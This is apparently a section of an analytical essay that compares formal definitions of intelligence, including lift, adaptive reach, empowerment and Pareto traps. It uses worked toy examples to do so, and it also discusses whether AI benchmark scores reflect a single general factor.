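In *Meaning & Agency*, Demski (2023) pointed out a deeper difficulty with Yudkowsky's optimisation power that also applies here. When a friend drives us to the airport, we might compare the result with what would happen if the friend turned at random at every junction, though we don't expect the friend to do that. To construct this baseline, we have to ignore the driver's competence while keeping everything we know about the roads and the car. We therefore have to identify the agent before we can calculate how much it achieves, so we can't use the calculation to find agents.

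A useful definition of "valid" reintroduces goals. If every physically possible outcome is valid, a robot that arranges the dust into an exact copy of a particular stain can have an enormous lift. Counting only clean outcomes as valid gives the robot a goal. A proof checker makes validity more objective than literary taste does, but somebody still has to decide which theorem is worth proving.

Lift also depends on power. Suppose two robots have the same model, with a fidelity of 0.1, but one has a stronger motor that raises its α from 1,000 to 10,000. Its maximum lift rises from 99.9 to 999.9, although its understanding is no better. The amount of gas has an even greater effect on the lift of Maxwell's demon. Chattopadhyay calculated that a demon sorting 100 nitrogen molecules by speed has a lift of between 70 and 2.4 billion, depending on the speed it selects for. Applying the same rule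 to a cubic millimetre of air gives a lift with hundreds of trillions of digits. The lift for a cubic centimetre would have a thousand times as many digits, although the demon would be no cleverer. Comparing systems with the same α and the same amount of material would remove much of this effect, as comparing sailors in the same boat did.

Finally, a high lift on one valid set doesn't show that a system can do anything else. A program that sorts a list of 20 names finds the only correct order out of about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible ones, so its lift is nearly 5,000 times the expert writer's. Chattopadhyay defines an average lift over many prompts or tasks, but one huge value can dominate it. If the sorting program had no lift on 999 other tasks, its average would still be about 2.4 × 10¹⁵, or five times the writer's score for a sentence.

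### Getting stuck on a good route

A system can also do well and have no way to do better. *Intelligence as Trajectory-Dominant Pareto Optimization* (Truong and Truong, 2026) defines intelligence as a property of whole trajectories and focuses on which ones remain accessible. It compares trajectories on several totals to be minimised, such as time and energy. One trajectory **dominates** another if it is no higher on any of these totals and lower on at least one. A cleaning route that takes 30 minutes and 15 watt-hours dominates one that takes 40 minutes and 20 watt-hours. If the faster route used more energy than the slower one, neither would dominate.

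A **Pareto trap** is a set of trajectories that small changes can't improve, although something better exists elsewhere. Suppose the robot uses the 40-minute route, and changing any one turn makes it longer. The 30-minute route goes behind the sofa and differs by six turns. A robot that accepts only immediate improvements will never find it, because it would first have to accept longer routes. Truong and Truong call the best result available inside the trap a "dynamic intelligence ceiling". More practice can bring the robot closer to this ceiling but not past it.

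Their Trap Escape Difficulty Index measures how hard it is to get out:

**index = αD + βS + γB**

D is the distance, in costs, to the better trajectories. S describes how rigid the trap's structure is, and B describes how strongly the agent sticks to its existing behaviour. The weights α, β and γ add up to 1 (this α is unrelated to the one in Chattopadhyay's theorems). An index of 0 means escape is trivial, and an index of 1 means it is practically impossible. Truong and Truong describe the index as independent of any learning algorithm, but B includes how much the agent explores, which depends on its algorithm. They admit they have no fixed procedure for estimating the index in large systems. They also measure the ceiling with a function "representing effective intelligence" that somebody else must supply, so the proposal doesn't yet rank systems by intelligence.

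The paper's only evidence is a toy model. An agent starts in state 0 of six states and has 30 steps. At each step it can stay where it is, move up one state, or jump to a random higher state at a greater cost. Each step has an immediate cost and an opportunity cost, which is smaller for an agent that stays in a higher state. A short-sighted agent picks the action with the lowest immediate cost, so it never leaves state 0. The supposedly trajectory-dominant agent follows a handwritten rule instead of comparing trajectories. It climbs to state 3 and then stays there, with a one-in-ten chance of trying a jump at each step.

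The model doesn't contain a Pareto trap by Truong and Truong's own definition. The short-sighted agent stays in state 0 and ends with an immediate cost of 3 and an opportunity cost of 30. Climbing to state 3 and staying there, without any jumps, has an immediate cost of 9.15 and an opportunity cost of 11.85. Climbing is better if the two costs count equally, because the total is 21 instead of 33. But it doesn't dominate staying in state 0, and no other trajectory does either, because staying there has the lowest immediate cost. The model does show that a short-sighted agent can miss a larger gain, but Legg and Hutter had already made that point with their playground slide.

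### Does adaptive reach supply the missing breadth?

*Intelligence as Useful Structure* deals with breadth more directly. It argues that neither prediction nor control is enough for intelligence, since a system can predict irrelevant fluctuations perfectly, or have a huge effect on the world while destroying itself. It then separates how widely a system succeeds from how efficiently it learns. **Adaptive reach** is the average probability of success over a chosen range of environments:

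**A = average over environments of S**

S is the system's probability of achieving the goal, or staying viable, in one environment. **Acquisition efficiency** is the useful information the system gains divided by the energy it dissipates while learning. A trained robot that no longer learns has an acquisition efficiency of zero. It may still score highly because of its adaptive reach, whereas it would not under Chollet's formula.

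A small calculation in the paper compares three agents. The task is like that of a vacuum cleaner whose sensor reports which of two rooms is dusty and which of two colours the doormat is, when only the dust matters. One agent learns to go to the dusty room, another memorises the right action for each combination of dust and colour, and the third stores only the colour. They train for eight rounds. The calculation then estimates reach over 1,000 environments with one to four irrelevant details, counting a success when an agent reaches a threshold of 0.8.

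| Agent | Useful information | Acquisition efficiency | Adaptive reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learns the rule | 1 bit | 0.0625 | 1.00 |
| Memorises every combination | 1 bit | 0.0417 | 0.54 |
| Stores only the colour | 0 bits | 0 | 0 |

The first two agents are equally accurate in training, but the memoriser often fails when new irrelevant details appear. Its reach is lower because it stored particular cases instead of the rule. The efficiency figures are less informative because they assume that the memoriser erases three bits per round and the others erase two, with each erasure using the least energy that physics allows.

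Adaptive reach does take breadth into account. A sorting program would score close to zero across a varied set of household tasks, however improbable its sorted lists were. But reach closely resembles Legg and Hutter's measure. It uses the probability of success instead of reward, and a range of environments that the tester chooses instead of weights based on simplicity. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* accepts that the standard of success is "a parameter of the framework" and doesn't come from physics alone.

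Unlike lift, reach also has no passive baseline. If a third of the test flats would stay clean by themselves, a robot that never moves has a reach of about 0.33. Subtracting the passive chance of success in each environment would fix this by giving the motionless robot zero. The result couldn't exceed 1 in any environment, so a single extreme result couldn't dominate the average. But rarity would then hardly matter, because reliable success would score 0.99 on a task with a baseline probability of one in a hundred and 0.999999 on one with a baseline probability of one in a million. Anyone who thinks the second achievement deserves much more credit has to decide how much more. Lift gives it about 10,000 times as much, and the same rule ranks the sorting program far above the expert writer.

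## Do the definitions agree about the same systems, and is there one thing they define?

Disagreements between definitions, like the one over the sorting program, are easier to understand with an invented example small enough to calculate by hand.

### Three agents and eight buttons

A machine has eight buttons. Pressing one of them always gives a reward of 1, and pressing any of the others gives 0. Each agent gets 100 presses on each of three such machines, called tasks 1, 2 and 3.

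Agent A has the right button stored for tasks 1 and 2 but nothing stored for task 3, so it presses at random there. Agent B has no stored answers. It tries the buttons in a random order until one gives a reward, then keeps pressing that button as long as it gives rewards. Agent C always presses at random.

A earns 100 in each of the first two tasks. B is equally likely to find the right button on any of its first eight presses, so on average it wastes 3.5 presses and earns 96.5 in every task. Pressing at random earns 12.5 on average, which is what C gets in every task and A gets in task 3.

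| Measure | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted reward, with a weight of 1/8 for task 3 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.11 |
| Weighted reward, with a weight of 1/64 for task 3 | 0.752 | 0.739 | 0.096 |
| Lift, first ten presses of task 1 | 1.07 billion | 134 million | 0 |
| Lift, last ten presses of task 1 | 1.07 billion | 1.07 billion | 0 |
| Rise in success rate through practice | none | from 12.5% to 100% | none |
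| Reward in task 1 if the paying button changes halfway | 50 | 92.5 | 12.5 |
| Empowerment | 3 bits | 3 bits | 3 bits |

The first two rows follow Legg and Hutter's recipe. The earnings are divided by 100 to keep each total at or below 1, and the weights are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, on the assumption that the tasks take one, two and three bits to describe. Because B searches, it scores 0.026 less than A across tasks 1 and 2, but it scores 0.105 more in task 3 and so has the higher total. If task 3 takes three more bits to describe, its weight falls to 1/64 and B's gain there falls to 0.013. A then has the higher total, although neither agent has changed. The two tie when the weight is exactly 1/32. This is a mild version of Leike and Hutter's result that, under some choice of weights, an agent that does nothing scores almost as high as possible.

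To calculate lift, we can use random pressing as the passive baseline and count a future as valid if the first ten presses in task 1 are all right. The baseline probability is 8⁻¹⁰, or about one in a billion. A always succeeds, while B succeeds only if its first guess is right, which happens one time in eight, so A's lift is eight times B's. If we use the last ten presses instead, both agents always succeed and their lifts are equal. By then B has known the answer for at least 82 presses and behaves just like an agent that knew it from the start.

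B scores higher on learning efficiency. A has nothing to learn in the first two tasks and fails to learn in the third, while B goes from guessing to certainty within eight presses. Chollet's full formula is stricter and would give even B zero, because it requires the test to go beyond the training, and here a program as short as "press button 5" passes both the training and the test. To score above zero, B would need to face something new after its practice, such as a machine where the rewarded button has the same colour but a different position.

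If the payout moves to another button after 50 presses, A keeps pressing its stored button and earns nothing more, so it does worse than C from then on. B wastes one press discovering the change and, on average, three more finding the new button. A test of flexibility therefore separates A from B much more clearly than reward in an unchanging task does.

Empowerment is the same for all three agents because it measures what the buttons can do, not how well an agent uses them. It is 3 bits (log₂ 8) if each button lights its own lamp, since an agent can then choose between eight visible results, and 1 bit if the agent can see only whether the machine has paid. Effective empowerment depends on an agent's actual choices, and it ranks C first. C's choices carry 3 bits on every press, while A's carry none in task 1 because A always does the same thing.

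### When lift and expected reward agree

Suppose we give an agent a reward of 1 if its whole trajectory is valid and 0 otherwise. Its expected reward is then simply P(V), the probability of a valid future. With δ as the baseline probability of V, the formula for lift becomes

**lift = expected reward / δ − 1**

For a fixed δ, the lift rises with the expected reward, so the two measures rank agents in the same order. For the first ten presses, the expected rewards are 1 for A and 1/8 for B, and A's lift is also eight times B's.

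The original game rewarded every correct press, so a slow start barely lowered B's total reward, whereas the all-or-nothing standard gives no credit for nine correct presses out of ten. If we use Chattopadhyay's graded version of lift, with the share of correct presses as the degree of validity, and include common futures as well as rare ones, A's lift in task 1 is 7 and B's is 6.72. The ratio of these lifts is close to the ratio of their rewards.

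Chattopadhyay suggests treating reward maximisation as a special case of changing the probabilities of trajectories. That is reasonable for a single task, but to combine several tasks we must also choose whether to average rewards or lifts. Both averages use the weights we give to the tasks, but averaging lifts also divides each reward by that task's δ, so tasks that are rarely completed by chance count for more.

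This can reverse a ranking. Suppose two tasks have equal weight, and random behaviour succeeds once in ten tries at the first and once in 1,000 at the second. One agent always succeeds at the first task and never at the second, so its average reward is 0.5 and its average lift is 4. Another agent never succeeds at the first task and succeeds a tenth of the time at the second, so its average reward is 0.05 but its average lift is 49.

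When δ is the same everywhere, this problem disappears and averaging takes breadth into account, though the choice of time window can still outweigh breadth. A and B had equal lifts over the last ten presses of task 1. If we include all three tasks, with weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, B's total is a sixth higher than A's because B also succeeds in task 3. Over the first ten presses, however, A's total is still almost seven times B's.

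### A thermostat, a table of answers, evolution and a language model

It is harder to say what the definitions imply about real systems than about the eight-button example. The stored-answer machine in the table below is a smaller version of Block's machine, and its stored answers cover every situation in some limited set of tasks. Most of the verdicts come from applying the definitions to cases that their creators didn't discuss.

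| Definition | Takes as given | Thermostat | Stored-answer machine | Evolution | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal measure | Rewards and a reference machine | Very low | High if its table covers the environments with the most weight | No score until someone identifies an agent, its actions and its rewards | Unknown; depends partly on how it receives rewards |
| Efficient cross-domain optimisation | Preferences, outcome weights, domains and a budget | A few bits in one domain | Many bits, but only where it has answers | Powerful but very inefficient | Effective in many domains; efficiency depends on whether training counts |
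| Skill-acquisition efficiency | A scope of tasks, a standard and a reference machine | Zero, because it never learns | Zero, because its skill is all prior knowledge | Very low, because it needs so much experience | High on new games, if it hadn't practised on similar ones |
| Adaptation with too little knowledge and time | The boundaries and lifetime of the system | None | None | Excluded, because no single system adapts | Some, within a session |
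| Regulation | A good set and a boundary | A good regulator | A good regulator if its table covers the disturbances | Depends on whether the system is a species or all life | Only if it controls something |
| Empowerment | Actions, sensors and a time horizon | At most 1 bit per step | The same as any program with the same actions and sensors | Undefined without actions and sensors | Tends to rise with access to tools |
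| Rare-valid lift | A baseline, valid futures and a level of detail | 97 in the heated room | The same as a thinker with the same outputs | Possibly enormous | About 6 × 10¹³ for GPT-5, on rough assumptions |

The definitions disagree about the stored-answer machine in the same way they disagree about A and B. The machine can produce the same results as a thinker, but it has no intelligence under definitions that require learning or adaptation.

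Evolution is a harder case, because it produces extraordinary results without being an obvious agent. Chattopadhyay proposes testing lift on biological sequences. Suppose one in a billion random sequences makes a working enzyme, and a lineage of bacteria always carries one that works. The lift is then about a billion. But the baseline could instead be a lineage that mutates without natural selection. If half of such lineages would still have a working enzyme after the same time, the lift is only 1. The first figure reflects selection over the enzyme's whole history, and the second reflects only its recent role in preserving the enzyme.

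Chattopadhyay claims that intelligence requires self-simulation, but natural selection doesn't simulate anything. If evolution has a high lift, either a high lift is not enough for intelligence or that claim is false.

How much experience a language model needs to learn something depends on whether we treat its training as part of the system. The model needed an enormous amount of text to acquire its skills, but once trained, it may learn a new game in fewer moves than a person does. We could likewise count the experience of a person's ancestors, but psychologists normally start counting at birth.

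### Can we add it all up?

Changing the weight of task 3 illustrates an argument against any single scale of intelligence. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) define intelligence almost as Legg and Hutter do, as the capacity to achieve goals in environments by using information. But they argue that adding up the results always requires arbitrary choices. They imagine someone who sorts all cognitive tasks into types, weights each type and calculates an overall score. One way of sorting and weighting the tasks might give a system 3.56, but there would always be another, about as plausible, that gave a very different score.

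Using the tasks people care about, as Chollet does, would narrow the choice. Chilson and Schwitzgebel object that this favours whatever our species happens to do well. Most human plans would fail in the deep sea or the middle of the sky, and by a dolphin's standards we might fall short because we can't communicate by echolocation. Chollet could accept this, because his stated aim is to measure a human-like range of abilities. The objection is serious for anyone who uses the same range to rank all possible minds.

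The argument about Models X and Y still allows many comparisons. B earns more than C in every task, so B ranks higher whatever positive weights we choose. A also ranks above C, because it does better in two tasks and equally well in the third. Only the order of A and B depends on the weights, so a single score is misleading only for pairs like these. Chilson and Schwitzgebel partly acknowledge this when they write that a single scale loses a great deal of information "to the extent correlations among different dimensions are weak". Experiments are needed to measure how weak those correlations are.

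Chilson and Schwitzgebel call AI a "strange intelligence" because it combines abilities and failures in ways that people don't. They conclude that one bizarre mistake doesn't show that a system lacks general intelligence, just as optical illusions don't show that people lack it. They also conclude that a high IQ score doesn't show that a machine can do much else. Both conclusions are sensible even for someone who believes in a single scale of intelligence, because one test is a small sample of what a system can do.

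The philosopher Tim Crane, whom Arnold (2026) interviews in *There Is No Scale of Intelligence*, rejects the scale for a different reason. He regards intelligence as an evaluative concept, like being moral or rational. People can think intelligently or unintelligently, so when we call someone's thinking intelligent, we are judging how well they think, not detecting a hidden ingredient that scientists could isolate and build into a computer. Crane adds that someone who is poor at mathematics may understand other people very well, and that whether we call this emotional intelligence depends on the context. He concludes that no scale runs from a bacterium at the bottom to the philosopher David Chalmers at the top, and that there is no such thing as superintelligence.

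Crane's starting point fits the definitions we have looked at, since someone always has to specify what counts as a reward, a valid future or a solved task. But an evaluative concept can still have a scale. "Good at chess" is evaluative, and chess ratings rank players well because everyone agrees on what it means to win. Crane therefore also has to claim that no standard for intelligence holds across contexts. His examples support this for everyday speech, but a scientist could still choose a standard and state it.

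His conclusion about superintelligence also goes too far. Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance "in virtually all domains of interest". Such a system would rank above people under almost any choice of weights, just as B ranks above C. The idea therefore doesn't require a single scale, whether or not such a system is possible or likely.

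### Realists and pluralists

In *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025) describe two positions that they think many AI researchers hold without stating. Realists believe that intelligence is one universal computational process, that science can discover it, and that we can rank systems by how closely they approximate it. Pluralists deny all three claims. They think intelligence consists of several processes with no common measure, each of which makes sense only in its own context.

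Oldenburg and colleagues treat these as the ends of a spectrum, which is wise, because their examples don't all fit neatly. They cite Chollet's puzzles as a realist attempt at a universal test, although Chollet rejected a single absolute scale for all possible agents. Legg and Hutter assume in their formula that performance can be added up across environments, but they never claimed that their definition was the only correct one. A person can find a common measure useful without believing that a single process lies behind it.

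The disagreement is clearest in the case of desert ants, which find their way home across featureless ground by tracking the distances and directions they have travelled. This method would work badly in a forest, where landmarks are more useful. Pluralists infer that no way of navigating is best everywhere. Realists reply that ants and people solve the same abstract problem of planning a good path under uncertainty, but in different ways. Pluralists answer that human observers impose the description "path planning", and that the ants are only following chemical gradients.

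That last answer conflicts with the example, in which the ants calculate their way home from distance and direction. Still, the pluralists have a point about who defines the problem. We can compare ants with people if the problem is getting home, but hardly anything except an ant can attempt it if the problem is getting home over sand with an ant's brain and energy supply. To call either of these "the" problem that the ant solves, we have to decide how much of its situation to include.

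Oldenburg and colleagues acknowledge a problem with pluralism. If any strategy that works in its niche counts as intelligent, every surviving species is intelligent and the word no longer distinguishes anything. They suggest that a pluralist might do better to study other properties, such as how dangerous a system is. But a pluralist can be more selective. Learning efficiency and reliable success are different properties, and each excludes many systems. Agent C has neither, and a tortoise's shell has no learning efficiency, even if it reliably protects the tortoise.

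### One word for two things?

Chen describes how Carnap dealt with a similar dispute about probability, in which scholars argued over whose definition was better. Carnap looked at what they were trying to define and found that some meant the degree to which evidence confirms a hypothesis, while others meant how often something happens in the long run. He thought no broader concept covered both, so anyone who discussed probability had to specify which one they meant.

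The word "intelligence" may also cover two concepts. "How well will this system do?" and "How quickly can it learn to do well?" are both good questions. In the first two tasks, A does better but B can learn to do well more quickly. Someone who knew the answers to both questions would have nothing left to discover about which agent was really more intelligent. Chen instead looks for one universal definition, because using the same word for different concepts causes misunderstandings. But giving the two concepts different names, as Carnap did, would also prevent misunderstandings.

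Some researchers have also tried to show that the definitions converge. Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, argue that AIXI, the agent with the highest universal intelligence, also maximises a form of empowerment. If so, goal achievement and control over options would coincide for the most intelligent agent, even if they differ for less intelligent ones.

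Hayashi and Takahashi's argument uses Self-AIXI, a version of AIXI that learns by predicting its own actions instead of searching through every possible future. They estimate empowerment as the information that the optimal agent's actions share with later results, minus a penalty. The penalty measures how far Self-AIXI's predicted policy is from the optimal policy. Under suitable assumptions, the penalty shrinks to zero as Self-AIXI learns, and they conclude that the agent ends up maximising empowerment.

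Removing the penalty makes the estimate accurate but doesn't increase the information being estimated. In task 1, the optimal agent presses the same button every time, so its actions carry no information. The machine's empowerment is still 3 bits, as it was for the random agent. Hayashi and Takahashi also say, more plausibly, that maximising reward often requires an agent to seek states where it has more control. That makes empowerment a common means to reward, a much weaker connection than being the same quantity.

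### Do abilities rise together?

Defenders of a single scale can reply by citing Spearman's finding that people's abilities usually rise together. Abilities could in principle vary independently, but if they usually rise together, a single number will describe them well. Researchers now test AI models for the same pattern, treating each model as a test-taker and each benchmark as a test. They look for the **first component**, the weighted combination of scores that accounts for as much of the variation between test-takers as possible. In people, it typically accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of that variation, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026).

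The figures for AI models are often higher. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reviews a study by David Ilić and Gilles Gignac in which a general factor accounted for 65.6 per cent of the variance. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), a single factor explained 75 per cent of the variance among 156 models on ten benchmarks. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) analysed a leaderboard snapshot from July 2026. The first component explained 79.4 per cent of the variance among the 96 model configurations with scores on all 12 benchmarks, and every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated.

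Scores can correlate even between tests that don't resemble each other. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found a median rank correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories, such as mathematics and coding. Within the same category, it was only slightly higher, at 0.79.

Part of the agreement comes from comparing old models with new ones. Almost any benchmark will rank a model from 2019 below one from 2025, so a wide range of release dates makes benchmarks look more alike. When Zhu adjusted for release date, the main factor's share of the variation common to the benchmarks fell from 74.5 to 59.6 per cent. The sample was too small to establish the size of the fall, and the uncertainty range included zero. The adjustment may also remove too much, because newer models really are better.

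Krakauer argues that the general factor has started to break up. On four benchmarks, the first component explained 92 per cent of the variance among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64 per cent after reasoning models appeared in September 2024. The second figure comes from four models, and Krakauer calls conclusions from such small samples provisional. When Krakauer pooled the models, adding them in order of release, the first component explained more than 90 per cent of the variance throughout.

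Krakauer also removed the general factor from the scores and found that the remaining correlations between five benchmarks were mostly negative, with an average of −0.24. Most of this effect is a mathematical result of removing the factor. The general factor gave the five benchmarks nearly equal weights, so once it is removed, each model's five remaining scores must add up to almost zero. If one is above zero, others have to be below it. With five scores that vary equally, the average correlation must then be about −0.25, even if there is no trade-off between abilities such as science and arithmetic. Competition mathematics and graduate-level science remained positively correlated, as did simple arithmetic problems and coding, and these pairings may still be informative.

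Zhu's other test is more useful because it checks whether a single number leaves out anything that helps predict performance. Zhu hid the scores on one benchmark at a time and predicted them from the other 11. For the four benchmarks that imitate paid work, a simple average of the other scores explained 77 per cent of the variance, and three factors explained 81 per cent. This improvement was small but consistent under the linear methods that predicted best, while under methods based on decision trees the simple average did better. Zhu concludes that these four benchmarks measure "neither one capability nor many".

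Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) reach a similar compromise in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They assume that one number can represent each model's capability, and this number predicts benchmark scores well, but they acknowledge that one model may be better at coding and another at interpreting images.

The number of further abilities depends partly on the method. Zhu notes that earlier researchers found three factors in one set of models and eight in another. *ADELE technical blog* uses conflicting results like these to question whether factor analysis can reveal the structure of AI abilities at all. It points out that psychologists needed decades to assemble tests covering most aspects of human intelligence, and that AI may need a different set of tests.

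### Why would one number work?

A strong general factor doesn't by itself show that a single ability causes it. Krakauer distinguishes psychometric g, a pattern in test scores, from psychological g, a single capacity that would explain the pattern. One can accept psychometric g without accepting psychological g, because test scores may correlate for other reasons. The tests may draw on overlapping sets of smaller abilities, or different abilities may help each other develop.

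Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possibilities for AI that would produce much the same benchmark scores. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on all sorts of tasks, so improving it makes a model better at everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them because customers want models that can do everything.

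Epoch AI found a hint of the contingent world in a second, weaker component, which it nicknamed "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude models scored highest on it. These models were good at carrying out tasks on a computer but comparatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics. That fits Anthropic's priorities at the time, so a company's choices may have shaped its models' profile. But the component was only borderline significant, and Epoch AI doesn't treat it as strong evidence. A better test would check whether the models with the highest general scores also did best on an uncontaminated benchmark of some unusual skill. Outsiders can't easily set up this test because they don't know what the models saw in training.

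Even if AI models shared a deep general ability, that wouldn't put people and machines on the same scale. The samples contain only models, many of which have similar designs and training data. GPT-5.6 Sol, which excelled at mathematics but did poorly at ARC's games, compared with a human player roughly as A compares with B. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, a guest in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), calls AI an "alien intelligence" and argues that we lack adequate ways to measure it. She recommends adapting the methods psychologists use with babies and animals, who, like AI, can't simply tell a researcher how they solved a problem.

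The correlations also provide little evidence about whether the definitions agree, because nearly all the benchmarks measure success at tasks. If mathematics and coding scores rise together, that supports a single scale of success, but it doesn't show that the most successful models learn from the least experience or make the best use of their options. To find that out, researchers would have to score the same systems by several definitions. Song and colleagues took a small step towards this by comparing empowerment with reward in web-browsing models, and their results were mixed.

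The answer may also depend on which systems researchers include. Including even one agent like A is enough to make weighted reward, lift, learning and flexibility disagree about which agents to favour. If every agent were like B or C, all four would favour the same agents, and it would be natural to think they measured one thing.
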